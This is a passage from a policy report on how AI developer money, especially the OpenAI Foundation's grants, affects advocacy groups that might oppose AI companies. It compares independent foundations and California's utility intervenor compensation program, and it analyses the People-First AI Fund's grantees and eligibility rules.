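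Even an unenforced subpoena can be expensive. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for, but every insurer he approached refused to sell him legal coverage, and at least one cited the dispute as the reason. A small nonprofit deciding whether to criticize OpenAI could reasonably conclude it would need a lawyer. Ross, the former commissioner, called the subpoenas "distressing".

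Johnston speculated that OpenAI may have wanted a map of "who they needed to buy off", but no evidence has emerged that the company used the subpoenas to choose its grantees.

### A grant to a member of the coalition

At least one critic did get a grant. PICO California, a network of faith and community organizers, had signed the January letter to Bonta and belonged to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. The Foundation gave it $450,000 in December, more than twice the average award. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition.

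This is strong evidence against the claim that OpenAI paid only its friends. It is weaker evidence about whether grantees will challenge the company where it has much to lose. McKellar said PICO would keep urging the Foundation to expand its grantmaking, a far easier request to grant than the coalition's main one, an independent board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the nonprofit and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". By contrast, the foundations created in the health insurance deals were governed separately from the companies whose wealth endowed them.

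The coalition was still pressing for that separation in May 2026. It wrote to Bonta that evidence from the Musk trial suggested OpenAI's leaders had judged governance plans by what they stood to gain personally. It asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to check whether the Foundation's board could police conflicts of interest. In another letter that year, reported by ArcaMax, it alleged self-dealing, citing stakes that Altman and other OpenAI figures held in Cerebras, a company that did business with OpenAI.

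Bonta could grant every one of these requests without the Foundation giving another dollar to a community group, and even much larger grants would not by themselves meet any of them. A watchdog like the Midas Project would have trouble taking part in either case. PICO's grant alone was at least six times what the Midas Project took in during the year before its subpoena, but Johnston would find it hard to investigate OpenAI credibly with OpenAI's money.

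## The case that opposition needs money the companies do not control

PICO California stayed in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition after taking the OpenAI Foundation's money, but the Foundation didn't have to choose PICO and may not renew the grant. According to the third view of developer money, a company that can pick and drop its grantees doesn't need to ask for silence, because it can pass over the groups it expects to cause trouble. On this view, anyone who wants to contest a developer for years needs other money, or company money whose recipients the company can't choose or drop.

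Companies sometimes fund advocates they agree with, as Anthropic did when it gave money to a group that wants AI regulated. But a group most needs secure funding when it disagrees with the company. The OpenAI Foundation now allows regranting, in which an intermediary picks the final recipients, but the Foundation can still stop paying the intermediary.

### Foundations outside the AI companies

Ten American foundations launched a joint effort, Humanity AI, in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the members as the MacArthur, Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders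 within them".

Most of the $500 million seems likely to go out through the members' own programs, and each member must make grants in at least one of five areas, such as democracy or labor, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). The members also pay into a smaller shared fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. Even the full pledge averages only $100 million a year, whereas the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months.

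The shared fund announced its first grants, worth more than $18 million, in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organizations that received $500,000 each. The AI Now Institute received its grant for policy research on holding AI's makers and users accountable for effects on labor, climate and government. The Center for Democracy and Technology received one for civil liberties work, including efforts to influence laws and regulations. TechEquity, a member of the coalition against OpenAI's restructuring, received one to hold the technology industry accountable.

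About half of the ten grants pay for work that might bring the recipient into conflict with a developer. The rest support journalism, art, foreign-policy analysis, advice for colleges that are adopting AI, and the Partnership on AI, a forum that includes the industry. Another $3 million will pay for AI Civics, which will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can direct the use of AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call planned for summer 2026.

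The European AI & Society Fund supports more openly adversarial work with much less money. *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* describes the fund's renewal of support for 14 groups for two years, at an average of about €64,000 a year each. Foxglove, which brings legal challenges against technology companies, received €160,000. It planned to contest the environmental costs of data centers, help newsrooms challenge Google's AI summaries of their work, and support more than 900 Amazon workers in a case about union-busting. European Digital Rights received €120,000 and planned to challenge harmful uses of AI through complaints and lawsuits. The largest grant, €200,000, went to the enforcement unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which works with regulators in the country where many large technology companies have their European base.

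Several of the European grantees also represent specific groups of people. The European Disability Forum works through national organizations of disabled people, and sex workers lead the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance. AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology have expertise and access to lawmakers, but they are not membership organizations, so the people affected cannot vote out their leaders.

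When announcing these grants, neither funder said that recipients must refuse corporate money. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, said its European grant was "structured to maintain our independence", but that refers to its independence from the fund. A Humanity AI grantee could apparently take $500,000 from the foundations and still accept a donation from an AI developer.

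A group can refuse such donations on its own, but it then has to replace the money, which is easier for a well-known national organization than for a neighborhood group. OpenAI's People-First AI Fund made 208 awards in its first round, while Humanity AI's first grants went to 12 organizations. If Humanity AI's open call matched the average grant in OpenAI's first round, about $195,000, it could fund about 50 more groups.

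### Whether the foundations are independent of technology

The money behind at least four of Humanity AI's founding members came from technology companies. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, David Packard co-founded Hewlett-Packard, and Mitch Kapor founded the software company Lotus. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. In recent years that company has earned most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla therefore depends on Google, a frontier AI developer, far more directly than the other three do.

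Old technology money is less of a problem than a large stake in the company a grantee wants to challenge. Foundations that invest in the stock market probably own some shares in Google or Microsoft, but they can spread their risk. Suppose 5% of the Ford Foundation's $16 billion endowment were in one developer, and a new law cut that developer's value by 1%. Ford would lose $8 million, or 0.05% of its endowment. The OpenAI Foundation would lose far more if OpenAI's value fell by the same percentage.

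Groups funded by independent foundations are safer from the companies they criticize, but they still have to please a funder that can cut them off. The European fund assessed 24 groups for renewal and ended its support for ten. A foundation may also lose interest in AI, or prefer research papers to lawsuits.

### How California makes utilities pay their opponents

Utility regulation offers a way to get money from a company without letting it choose who receives it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates private electric, gas, water and telephone companies. In 1981 the CPUC began compensating groups that represent customers in its cases, and the legislature wrote the program into law a few years later. Lawyers call these groups intervenors because they join a case that someone else started. The CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program* and the California State Auditor's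 *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) describe how a group gets its costs back:

1. The group joins the case. A utility that wants to raise its prices or charge customers for past spending has to ask the commission, and a judge usually holds a conference to plan the case. Within 30 days of that conference, the group gives notice that it will claim compensation and estimates its costs. It must show that it represents customers and that taking part would cause it financial hardship. It can meet the hardship test by showing that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of fighting the case.
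2. The group opposes the utility. It can demand information, hire experts to testify, cross-examine the utility's witnesses and file legal arguments.
3. The commission decides the case. The group then has 60 days to claim its costs, with timesheets for every hour.
4. The commission decides the claim. The group must have made a "substantial contribution", which means that its facts, arguments or recommendations substantially helped the commission reach its decision. The commission has 75 days to rule and can reduce hours, hourly rates or payment for duplicated work.
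5. The utility pays the group. State law lets it raise its rates to collect the sum from its customers, as the CPUC has explained. In a case that affects a whole industry, the commission can pay from a fund that customers also finance.

The utility can object to a claim, but it can't choose its opponent or end the payments because it lost. Its customers ultimately pay, on the theory that they benefit when someone checks the utility's figures. Their rates also cover the utility's own lawyers and experts, so without the program they would be funding only one side.

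The program covers only work on the commission's cases. A group still needs other money to organize members, campaign for a law or sue in court.

*Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes another method California considered in the early 1980s: putting advocates' fundraising appeals in the envelopes with customers' utility bills. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) took the issue to the US Supreme Court, which found that such a requirement could violate a utility's right to free speech. A law that made a chatbot display appeals from its maker's critics would probably face the same objection. Making the company pay for its opponents' work would not force it to distribute their message.

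### An award of $246,912.50

PG&E asked the commission in December 2022 to let it charge customers for wildfire prevention and other costs. The request included about $349 million for trimming and removing trees near power lines in 2021. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, argued that customers should pay none of the tree costs, and proposed a $234 million cut as an alternative. TURN focused on instructions PG&E issued in October 2021, which led crews to remove far more trees instead of trimming them.

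In September 2025 the commission refused to let PG&E charge customers for $217 million of the $349 million. It calculated the cut in its own way but cited the same October instructions and the rising cost per tree. TURN had divided the work with the state's consumer advocate, and no other party challenged the tree program. This makes TURN's contribution unusually easy to see, although the commission might have found some of the problems itself.

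TURN then claimed $246,912.50, about a tenth of one percent of the disallowed amount. According to the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026), most of this was for 213.5 hours that TURN's general counsel worked in 2023, at $840 an hour. Another $54,753.75 went to an outside expert. The commission approved the full claim in April 2026 and ordered PG&E to pay within 30 days, so TURN's payment did not depend on whether a foundation or company liked its argument.

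### Late payment and the regulator's judgment

The commission took 139 days to decide TURN's claim, though the legal limit is 75. In another *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026), from May, it took 195 days to approve $289,380. The California State Auditor found that the commission decided only 6% of claims on time from 2008 through 2012, and that 30% of its decisions were more than six months late.

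The wait is much longer counted from the start of the work. One frequent participant told Westbrook and colleagues that payment arrived on average about 30 months after a case opened. A newly hired lawyer could therefore cost the organization money for two and a half years before bringing any in. Some groups borrow at 9% or 10% interest to cover the gap. The commission adds interest to late awards, but at a much lower rate, so a group can win its full claim and still lose money. One intervenor took its banker to meet a commissioner to show the strain the delays caused.

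A group's compensation also depends on the regulator's opinion of its work. The law defines a substantial contribution as one that is substantial "in the judgment of the commission", as the CPUC noted in an earlier decision. Small Business Utility Advocates, which represents small firms, claimed $94,957.78 for its work in a case about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Small Business Utility Advocates* (2026) awarded it $52,567. The commission accepted that the group had helped secure at least $2 million for small businesses and had made a useful argument about taxes. But it found that the group's input on several other issues had "minimal influence", and warned it to take a distinct position in future to avoid further cuts.

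This scrutiny protects customers from paying for filler, but it could make a group wary of offending the commission. Judges also apply the rules differently. One intervenor told Westbrook and colleagues that it had received three different hourly rates for the same outside lawyers in three cases. In Wisconsin, where commissioners decide on the awards, advocates said that the treatment of environmental groups had varied with the commissioners' politics.

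A group can have trouble getting paid even after the company it opposes gives up. AT&T abandoned its attempt to buy T-Mobile in 2011, before the CPUC had decided whether to approve the deal. The commission still compensated the groups that had raised concerns about the deal, and AT&T challenged the payments. A state appeals court ruled in 2016 that the commission could pay for contributions to specific orders or rulings in the case, but not for virtually everything the groups had done. If an AI program used the same rule, a developer could shelve a product before the final decision and leave its opponents to cover much of their own costs.

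### Do established groups get most of the money?

A more basic objection is that these programs favor organizations that already know how to use them. In California, ten groups received 84% of the $25.5 million the commission awarded from 2008 through 2012. Regulators and advocates call such groups "frequent flyers". Unlike a tenants' union with one organizer, they have lawyers who know the rules and enough cash to wait for payment.

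The state auditor's findings are a partial answer. Participants in the 15 cases the auditor reviewed represented a wide range of interests, including environmental concerns, low-income and minority customers, and particular regions. A few expert groups can represent many people, and PG&E's customers benefited from TURN's work on the tree program whether or not they had heard of TURN. But one person interviewed by Westbrook and colleagues said that customers close to losing their utility service often had no voice, even when compensation was available.

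States can also change who decides and when groups get paid. Westbrook and colleagues found 13 states with active programs, more than half of which approve grants at the start of a case. Two of the authors work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which helps communities take part in utility cases, so they are sympathetic to such programs. They describe several alternatives to California's model:

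| State | Source of the money | Who decides | When recipients are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The utility in the case, then its customers | The utility commission | After the decision |
| Michigan | A charge on utilities based on their revenue | An independent board | Up to 85% as costs arise, the rest after a final report |
| Indiana | A trust funded by legal settlements with utilities | A board representing the parties to the first settlement | Within 30 days of submitting receipts |
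| New York | Fees from companies that apply to build energy projects | State siting officials | Before or during the case |

Michigan's governor appoints the five members of the board that awards its grants, who may not have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups seeking grants. This removes the regulator's power over its critics' income, and early approval reduces the risk for small groups. Yet the board's $2.1 million in grants in 2024 went to only five organizations. Maine used to decide on compensation at the end of a case, and nobody applied. It moved the decision to the beginning in 2024, and by May 2026 it had received one application.

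Earlier payment therefore helps groups with cash but doesn't get them a lawyer who understands the procedure. Westbrook and colleagues also recommend outreach, training and technical help. A program for AI would need them too, because a neighborhood group would have at least as much trouble questioning a developer's safety tests as questioning a utility's accounts.

### What a copy for AI would need

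The most important thing missing is a regulator that developers must satisfy. PG&E needed the CPUC's permission to charge customers for its tree work, so TURN's evidence could cost it $217 million. American developers generally don't need permission to release a model or set its price. Even California's SB 53 doesn't create hearings where the public can contest a release.

A regulator would also need to hold proceedings that outsiders could join, with a right to see evidence and question the company. The company could question them too, as PG&E did when it sent TURN requests for information. TURN included the time it spent answering in its claim, and the commission paid for that time. The Midas Project had no such program to cover its costs when OpenAI subpoenaed it.

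Finally, the law would have to require someone to pay. An electric utility can pass the cost on to customers, who usually have no other supplier, but an AI developer's customers may be able to switch. A charge on every large developer in proportion to its revenue, like Michigan's charge on utilities, would avoid penalizing only the company whose case came up first. New York's application fees are another option, since the company pays before anyone knows who will oppose it. But those fees go only to local public agencies, so a version for AI would have to make nonprofits and unions eligible too.

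A smaller version could start without a new regulator. Indiana created its trust without legislation, using $3 million from a settlement over an abandoned nuclear plant. A state attorney general who settled a lawsuit with an AI developer could ask for a similar trust, with no seat on its board for the developer.

Utility commissions already hear cases about AI data centers. The CPUC has approved an interim rule for connecting large electricity users, such as these data centers, to PG&E's network. TURN proposed a fee to help allocate the connection costs, and a brief filed with the CPUC called it a reasonable option. In a case like this, a consumer group can contest who pays for the power lines but not what the developer does with the power.

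## What OpenAI's People-First AI Fund has paid for

By October 2026 the People-First AI Fund had made 377 grants totaling $100 million. Most of the groups in the first open round provide services or work with young people. About one in six groups in that round sue, lobby or organize, usually against landlords, employers or public agencies rather than AI companies. The clearest exception is PICO California, which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

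### Three sets of grants

The fund made its first awards in December 2025. They were OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to that point, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Two more sets of awards followed in 2026.

| Announced | Total | Recipients | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community groups | About $195,000 |
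| Early 2026 | $9.5 million | Five health organizations and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism | About $1.6 million |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 groups in 35 states and Washington, D.C. | About $307,000 |

A few groups won grants in both open rounds, so the number of separate recipients is somewhat below 377.

OpenAI named the recipients of the first two sets without saying how much each one got, so the averages don't show what any one group received. The two first-round awards known from press interviews were $90,000 for the Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras and $450,000 for PICO California.

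Grant sizes probably vary so much because the recipients' budgets do. The Grant Brief (2026), a newsletter for fundraisers, reported that a 2026 grant could be up to 10% of a group's annual operating budget. The Pittsburgh orchestra's 2025 grant was exactly 10% of its budget. Under a 10% cap, a youth center that spends $600,000 a year can get at most $60,000, while a legal aid office that spends $8 million can get up to $800,000.

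The average award rose from $195,000 to $307,000. If every 2026 award stayed within the cap, the recipients' budgets must have averaged at least $3 million. The average may have risen simply because the Foundation chose bigger organizations the second time, or made a few large grants to intermediaries that pass money on.

### What the first 208 groups do

OpenAI published the full list of first-round recipients, with the states each one serves and short descriptions of 18 of them. The table covers only that round and counts each group once, under what appears to be its main activity, based on its name, what it is generally known for, and OpenAI's description if there is one. Job training for adults, help for small businesses and the work of churches count as services. Libraries count as education. A group that teaches children music counts as arts, but one that uses dance to teach girls about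 technology counts as education.

| Main activity | Groups | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 83 | 40% | Franklin Food Bank, Camai Community Health Center |
| Youth and education | 48 | 23% | Code Girls United, Ephrata Public Library |
| Organizing or advocacy | 26 | 13% | PICO California, Defend Our Health |
| Arts and culture | 23 | 11% | Illinois Philharmonic Orchestra, Keshet Dance Company |
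| Journalism | 9 | 4% | Capital B News, Radio Bilingüe |
| Legal aid and legal advocacy | 7 | 3% | Upsolve, Youth Law Center |
| Unclear | 12 | 6% | Progress for Good, Iola Foundation |

Some of these groups could be classified differently. Springboard to Opportunities, in Mississippi, counts as a service group because it helps residents of federally subsidized housing with school and work. But it also started what OpenAI calls the country's first and longest-running guaranteed income program, which others might call advocacy. Maui Roots Reborn gives immigrants on Maui legal help as well as financial and social support. Even if all 12 unclear groups and another ten service groups were counted as organizing or legal groups, those two categories would make up only about a quarter of the list.

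The counts also don't show how the money was divided. An organizing network with a budget of several million dollars may have received more than five small youth programs combined.

Seventy-one of the 208 groups, about a third, are listed under California alone, a state with about 12% of the country's population. OpenAI said the high share reflected its commitment to its home state. A critic would point out that California's attorney general had just decided whether to accept OpenAI's restructuring. Californian charities may also have been more likely to hear about the fund and apply because the Nonprofit Commission had spent the spring meeting them.

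A third of the grants went to one state, which counts against one of the complaints on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the Foundation had spread its money across as many politicians' constituencies as it could.

### What the groups planned to do with the money

OpenAI said many of the first-round groups had not used AI or had only begun to explore it. Their plans were modest. The Arc of Madison County, in Alabama, was looking at how AI might help in special education and in preparing people with developmental disabilities for work. Healthy Archuleta, in rural Colorado, wanted to see whether AI could improve a food exchange that connects local growers with shoppers.

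Some of the grants seem to pay mainly for recipients' ordinary work. Service to School (2026), which helps veterans apply to college, said its grant would pay for more outreach to people leaving the military, better matching of applicants with mentors, improved data tools for staff, and more one-to-one advising. It did not mention AI in any of these four items. Its chief executive, Sydney Matthes, praised the grant for adding capacity "without replacing or automating the human relationships" that its advising depends on.

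Unrestricted money is supposed to allow this, and the fund's name is slightly misleading as a result. A good part of the $40.5 million may have gone to salaries and databases that have little to do with AI. The veterans would be fine with that, but the number of groups funded would then be a poor measure of how many communities are learning to use AI, let alone influencing how companies build it.

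The 2026 round focused more narrowly on community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. According to the OpenAI Foundation, applicants mostly hoped AI would save staff time by translating documents, explaining benefits rules or helping with donor outreach. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable and is exploring an AI companion that would help newcomers discover jazz. The August Wilson African American Cultural Center in Pittsburgh wants help with administration. The Library Foundation of Los Angeles supports a 73-location library system that offers free access to AI tools.

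Legal aid counts as a community support service in this scheme, but organizing has no category of its own. A network of congregations that wanted to press a county over its use of AI would have had to apply as a service provider or perhaps a cultural organization. That may be one reason the groups the Foundation highlighted in 2026 include legal aid offices and newsrooms but no organizing network like PICO.

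The Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina won grants in both rounds, so the 2025 grant may have contributed to its success with schools' Medicaid revenue. But the institute was already helping school districts find public money when OpenAI first funded it, and the Foundation hasn't said how much of the improvement came afterward.

### The $9.5 million for health and journalism

The Foundation's board directed the remaining $9.5 million of the first $50 million to organizations it considered ready to use AI on a larger scale. These were board-directed grants, made without an open call, and on average they were about eight times the size of the first community grants. The OpenAI Foundation named six recipients:

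- CareMessage sends health information and appointment help by text message to low-income patients. It has reached 22 million people and is adding AI to its platform.
- Dollar For, the medical-debt group, has supported more than 47,000 patients.
- Every Cure scores about 3,000 approved drugs against about 18,500 diseases, or roughly 55 million possible pairs.
- The Manton Center at Boston Children's Hospital is building a low-cost AI assistant that helps doctors reanalyze the genetic data of patients with undiagnosed rare diseases.
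- OCHIN supports digital tools at more than 2,200 clinics and other care sites, and will start a national program to help them adopt AI.
- The Lenfest Institute for Journalism will work with Axios Media and others to train local reporters to use AI tools.

These projects could plausibly do a lot of good. A family that has waited years for a diagnosis would presumably prefer a working genetics tool to a community meeting about AI. Dollar For takes the patient's side against a more powerful institution, the hospital. But none of the six projects involves representing people in a dispute with an AI developer, and a successful health project would give OpenAI a good example of what AI can do.

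### Grantees that sue, lobby or organize

Four grantees show how this kind of work can touch on AI without becoming a challenge to an AI company.

The California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation sues and lobbies on behalf of farmworkers and other low-income people in rural California. Its usual opponents are growers, labor contractors and state agencies. OpenAI included it in the 2025 list but didn't say what the foundation would do with the grant. If a contractor used AI to set piece rates or monitor crews, the foundation might well object, but any lawsuit would most likely be against the contractor.

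The Alliance for a Better Community advocates for Latino residents of Los Angeles, particularly on education and health. That usually means pressing school officials and local government. OpenAI didn't describe the alliance's plans either. If someone proposed putting an AI tutor in every classroom, the alliance would have a reason to take a position on a developer's product, and it could oppose the purchase before the school board.

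Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, a 2026 grantee, gives free civil legal help to people in Kern County, California, who face poverty, unstable housing or disability. The other side in such cases is typically a landlord, a creditor or an agency that has denied someone benefits. The office is piloting AI tools for client intake and for producing material in several languages.

Federal rules may limit an office like this more than the funder's wishes do. Many legal aid offices take money from the Legal Services Corporation, a federally funded nonprofit that bars them from bringing class actions and from most kinds of lobbying. The restrictions generally extend to work paid for by private donations. Such an office could use OpenAI's unrestricted grant to represent one tenant whom a landlord's screening software had wrongly rejected, but it could not bring a class action for all the tenants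 the software had rejected.

JustFix works with New York renters against landlords. Renters have some say over its AI tools, but their dispute with landlords is still about rent, and an AI developer's model would at most be one tool they use in it.

The Foundation's one-line profiles of the four groups mention no work to hold AI companies to account. This is weak evidence that the groups do none, because a funder is unlikely to advertise a campaign against its own company there. The profiles do show that the Foundation values its legal and housing grantees' use of AI to serve more people.

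Other groups on the 2025 list have the skills to fight a developer and could easily find a reason to do so.

| Grantee | Whom it speaks for | Usual opponents | How AI could become an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute for Workers' Rights | Employees | Employers | Software that screens applicants or monitors staff |
| Youth Law Center | Children in foster care and juvenile justice | State and county agencies | Software that scores a child's risk |
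| Just Harvest Education Fund | Low-income people around Pittsburgh | Agencies that run food and cash benefits | Automated decisions about eligibility |
| Dolores Huerta Foundation | Residents of California's Central Valley | School districts and local governments | Surveillance in schools or by police |
| PICO California | Congregations and their neighborhoods | State and local officials | OpenAI's restructuring, which it opposed |

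In every row but the last, the AI company would be only indirectly involved in the dispute. A worker rejected by a hiring program would ordinarily complain about the employer. The employer bought the program from a vendor, which may have built it on a model from OpenAI or a competitor. A lawyer could try to hold the vendor or the developer responsible, but that is a harder case than most legal aid offices handle. Grantees may therefore leave AI companies alone for reasons unrelated to who funds them.

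PICO's dispute was different because OpenAI itself was making the decision. The Dolores Huerta Foundation was connected to OpenAI in another way, because its founder sat on the commission that recommended community grants.

The Income Movement Foundation, the Income to Support All Foundation and Capitalists for Shared Income, all in the advocacy category, campaign for a form of guaranteed income. Their cause matters a great deal if AI replaces many workers, and the OpenAI Foundation has said it wants to explore new ways to distribute AI's economic gains. A campaign to fund a guaranteed income from general taxation would cost OpenAI little, but one for a special tax on AI companies could reduce the value of the Foundation's own shares. The grants show that OpenAI will support a large change in economic policy, but they would be better evidence that it tolerates opposition if one of the groups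 campaigned for the special tax.

### Grantees whose clients may have a complaint about ChatGPT

Mental health is a more immediate source of possible conflict. The 2025 list includes the Suicide Prevention Coalition of Eagle Valley in Colorado, the crisis service Gryphon Place in Michigan, and Silence the Shame in Georgia. Be Loud Studios, a youth radio group in New Orleans, was exploring how to bring young people's views into discussions of AI and mental health.

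Newsday reported that when OpenAI made these grants, it faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or created harmful delusions in people with no history of mental illness. That same week, the for-profit company invited applications for $2 million in grants, separate from the People-First AI Fund, for research on AI and mental health. It expected to give most of that money to nonprofits.

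A crisis counselor who keeps hearing about conversations with ChatGPT has information that families, courts and regulators need. If the counselor's employer has a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the employer could report the pattern privately to OpenAI, publish it, or give evidence in a lawsuit. Private reporting might get a dangerous feature fixed faster than a lawsuit would, but it would leave the public dependent on OpenAI to disclose the problem. There is no sign that any of these groups has faced such a choice, or that the Foundation has asked any of them to stay quiet.

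The 23 arts groups have a less urgent version of the same problem. Writers, artists and publishers have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission, and a mural project or a theater could speak up for its artists in these disputes. The arts projects the Foundation highlighted in 2026 involve AI for administration, archives and audiences, none of which requires the recipient to take a position on training data.

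### Newsrooms

Local newsrooms can do an AI developer a lot of harm by finding out what it has done, though they don't represent anyone in the way a union or a lawyer does. Nine of the 2025 grantees work in journalism, including Los Angeles Public Press, the Long Beach Journalism Initiative, Seattle's *International Examiner* and the Native American Journalists Association.

Two of the nine cover subjects that lead naturally to AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, so neither needs a specialist AI reporter to write about them. Mongabay reports on the environment, including the electricity and water that data centers use. Capital B reports on Black communities, some of which live near proposed data centers or the power plants that would supply them.

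OpenAI's journalism grants emphasize using AI much more than investigating it. Lenfest's grant pays for training in AI tools. Honolulu Civil Beat, which received a 2026 grant, uses AI to make records of the Hawaii legislature easier to search, which may well help its reporters hold politicians to account. Other recipients want to translate their reporting or try new business models.

Those aims are reasonable for newsrooms that are short of money, and an unrestricted grant can also pay for an investigation of a data center. It would help to know whether any grantee has used one that way. If a newsroom published a damaging investigation of OpenAI during its grant and then won another grant, that would be much better evidence of the Foundation's tolerance for criticism than a promise of editorial independence.

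In the 2026 round, the Foundation supported some newsrooms through intermediaries rather than directly. The American Journalism Project raises money for and supports a network of nonprofit newsrooms. The Colorado News Collaborative works with 200 news organizations and is coordinating an AI learning network for the state. If the Foundation stopped paying an intermediary because of one newsroom's story, newsrooms uninvolved in the story could lose money too.

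Publishers may also have claims against OpenAI. Several, including *The New York Times*, have sued it for using their articles to train its models. A small newsroom is unlikely to bring such a case alone, but it might join other publishers in one, and it would then be suing the company its funder controls.

### The Foundation's other money

The two years of the People-First AI Fund total $100 million, the same amount the Foundation has committed to a single partner, the Common Health Coalition. Makanju set the coalition an initial goal of doubling hepatitis C cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and later work may include HIV prevention and some curable cancers. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba described an initial commitment of $250 million on jobs and the economy, for grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own work. Apart from the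 $25 billion it promised in October 2025 with no time frame, the Foundation's largest commitment is the $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 to spend over one year. The 2026 community fund makes up 5% of that pledge, which also covers Alzheimer's research, work on AI's effects on children's mental health, and other programs. These sums overlap or cover different periods, so adding them would exaggerate the total.

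The $250 million could matter most to people who stand to lose from AI, because part of it is meant for workers and communities facing displacement. But the money need not go to organizations those workers control. According to NDTV, the Foundation said it would run some programs itself and give grants to many kinds of organizations, and it expressed interest in AI simulations of how economies might change. It promised its first initiatives later in 2026.

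In early November, none of the ten latest headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page was about an award from the $250 million to a worker organization. They covered city services, voice technology, public health data and forecasting for small farmers, among other things. The smaller community fund had given some money to workers' groups, including the National Institute for Workers' Rights and the Laborers' Community Service and Training Foundation in its first round. Neither is a union that could bargain with an employer over replacing its members with AI.

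## Who chose the grantees, and under what rules

The OpenAI Foundation's board made the final decision on every 2025 grant, after a review by people OpenAI had brought in. Nearly all the directors also sat on the board of the company a grantee might want to oppose. The eligibility rules had already excluded many of OpenAI's likeliest opponents, including most volunteer groups and every university research center, though most of these rules also serve ordinary administrative purposes.

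### A 2025 application from start to finish

Applicants had from September 8 to October 8, 2025, to register on OpenAI's grant portal and answer four questions. OpenAI said it could not hold individual discussions about proposals. Two days into the application period, after many inquiries, it clarified that it would not consider programs or departments of larger institutions, even if their own budgets were small.

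Daniel Zingale, who had convened the Nonprofit Commission, helped the Foundation turn the Commission's advice into a working fund. According to OpenAI, his team reviewed every application together with outside grantmaking experts, advisers and members of the Commission. Humans carried out the review in several stages. The team then recommended a list of groups to the board, which announced the winners in December.

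Nearly 3,000 groups applied and 208 won grants, a success rate of about 7%. The rate among eligible applicants was probably higher, but OpenAI hasn't said how many applicants were ineligible. The GitLab Foundation recently chose 16 of 800 applicants, or 2%, for grants from an economic opportunity fund that OpenAI also supports, according to Granted AI's *People-First AI Fund (2026)*.

It's plausible that people read all 3,000 applications. At 20 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for three people. Comparing the finalists would have taken more time.

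When OpenAI announced the grants, it named no reviewer except Zingale and did not explain how the reviewers scored applications or how many groups they recommended. The number of recommendations would help most in working out whether the reviewers or the board chose the grantees. The reviewers effectively made the choice if they recommended exactly 208 groups and the board approved them all, but if they recommended 250, for example, the directors removed 42 for reasons OpenAI has not made public.

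The announcement also included no policy on conflicts of interest. The Dolores Huerta Foundation won a grant. Huerta had sat on the Commission, and some of its members helped with the review. OpenAI didn't say which members took part or whether reviewers stepped aside when they had a connection to an applicant. Huerta may have had no part in the review, and her foundation would have been a strong candidate anyway.

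### How the rules narrowed the field

| Rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | US public charity under section 501(c)(3) | Same |
| Annual budget | Below $10 million, and usually above $500,000 | $500,000 to $10 million, with priority for $1 million to $8 million |
| Parts of larger institutions | Barred | Barred, with university institutes and think tanks given as examples |
| Fiscally sponsored projects | Barred | Barred |
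| Regranting | Barred | Open to selected intermediaries with operating budgets under $15 million |
| Experience with AI | Not required | Not required, but applicants needed a genuine interest in AI |
| Subject | AI literacy, community innovation, economic opportunity | Support services, arts and culture, journalism |

A fiscally sponsored project has no charity status of its own and receives donations through an established charity. New campaigns often start this way because getting their own status takes time. The charity requirement also excluded labor unions and 501(c)(4) advocacy groups.

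The $500,000 minimum shut out the smallest watchdogs. The Midas Project, for example, was far too small to qualify in 2026. A minimum still makes sense for a funder that wants audited accounts and has thousands of applications to read. The Foundation also had reason to exclude university centers, whose professional fundraisers might have won much of the money that went to food banks and youth programs.

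The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 application had five questions, and the answers could total no more than 1,450 words. The first four covered the group's mission, the most urgent problem its community faced, its results over the past year, and how it earned trust. Only the fifth was about AI. The application had no question about whether the applicant had ever criticized, lobbied against or sued an AI company.

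### Three invented applicants

A legal aid office with a $4 million budget represents tenants and people who have lost disability benefits. It meets every 2026 rule, and legal aid was one of that year's priorities. A grant could be up to 10% of its budget, or $400,000. The office wants to try translation software, so it can easily answer the AI question.

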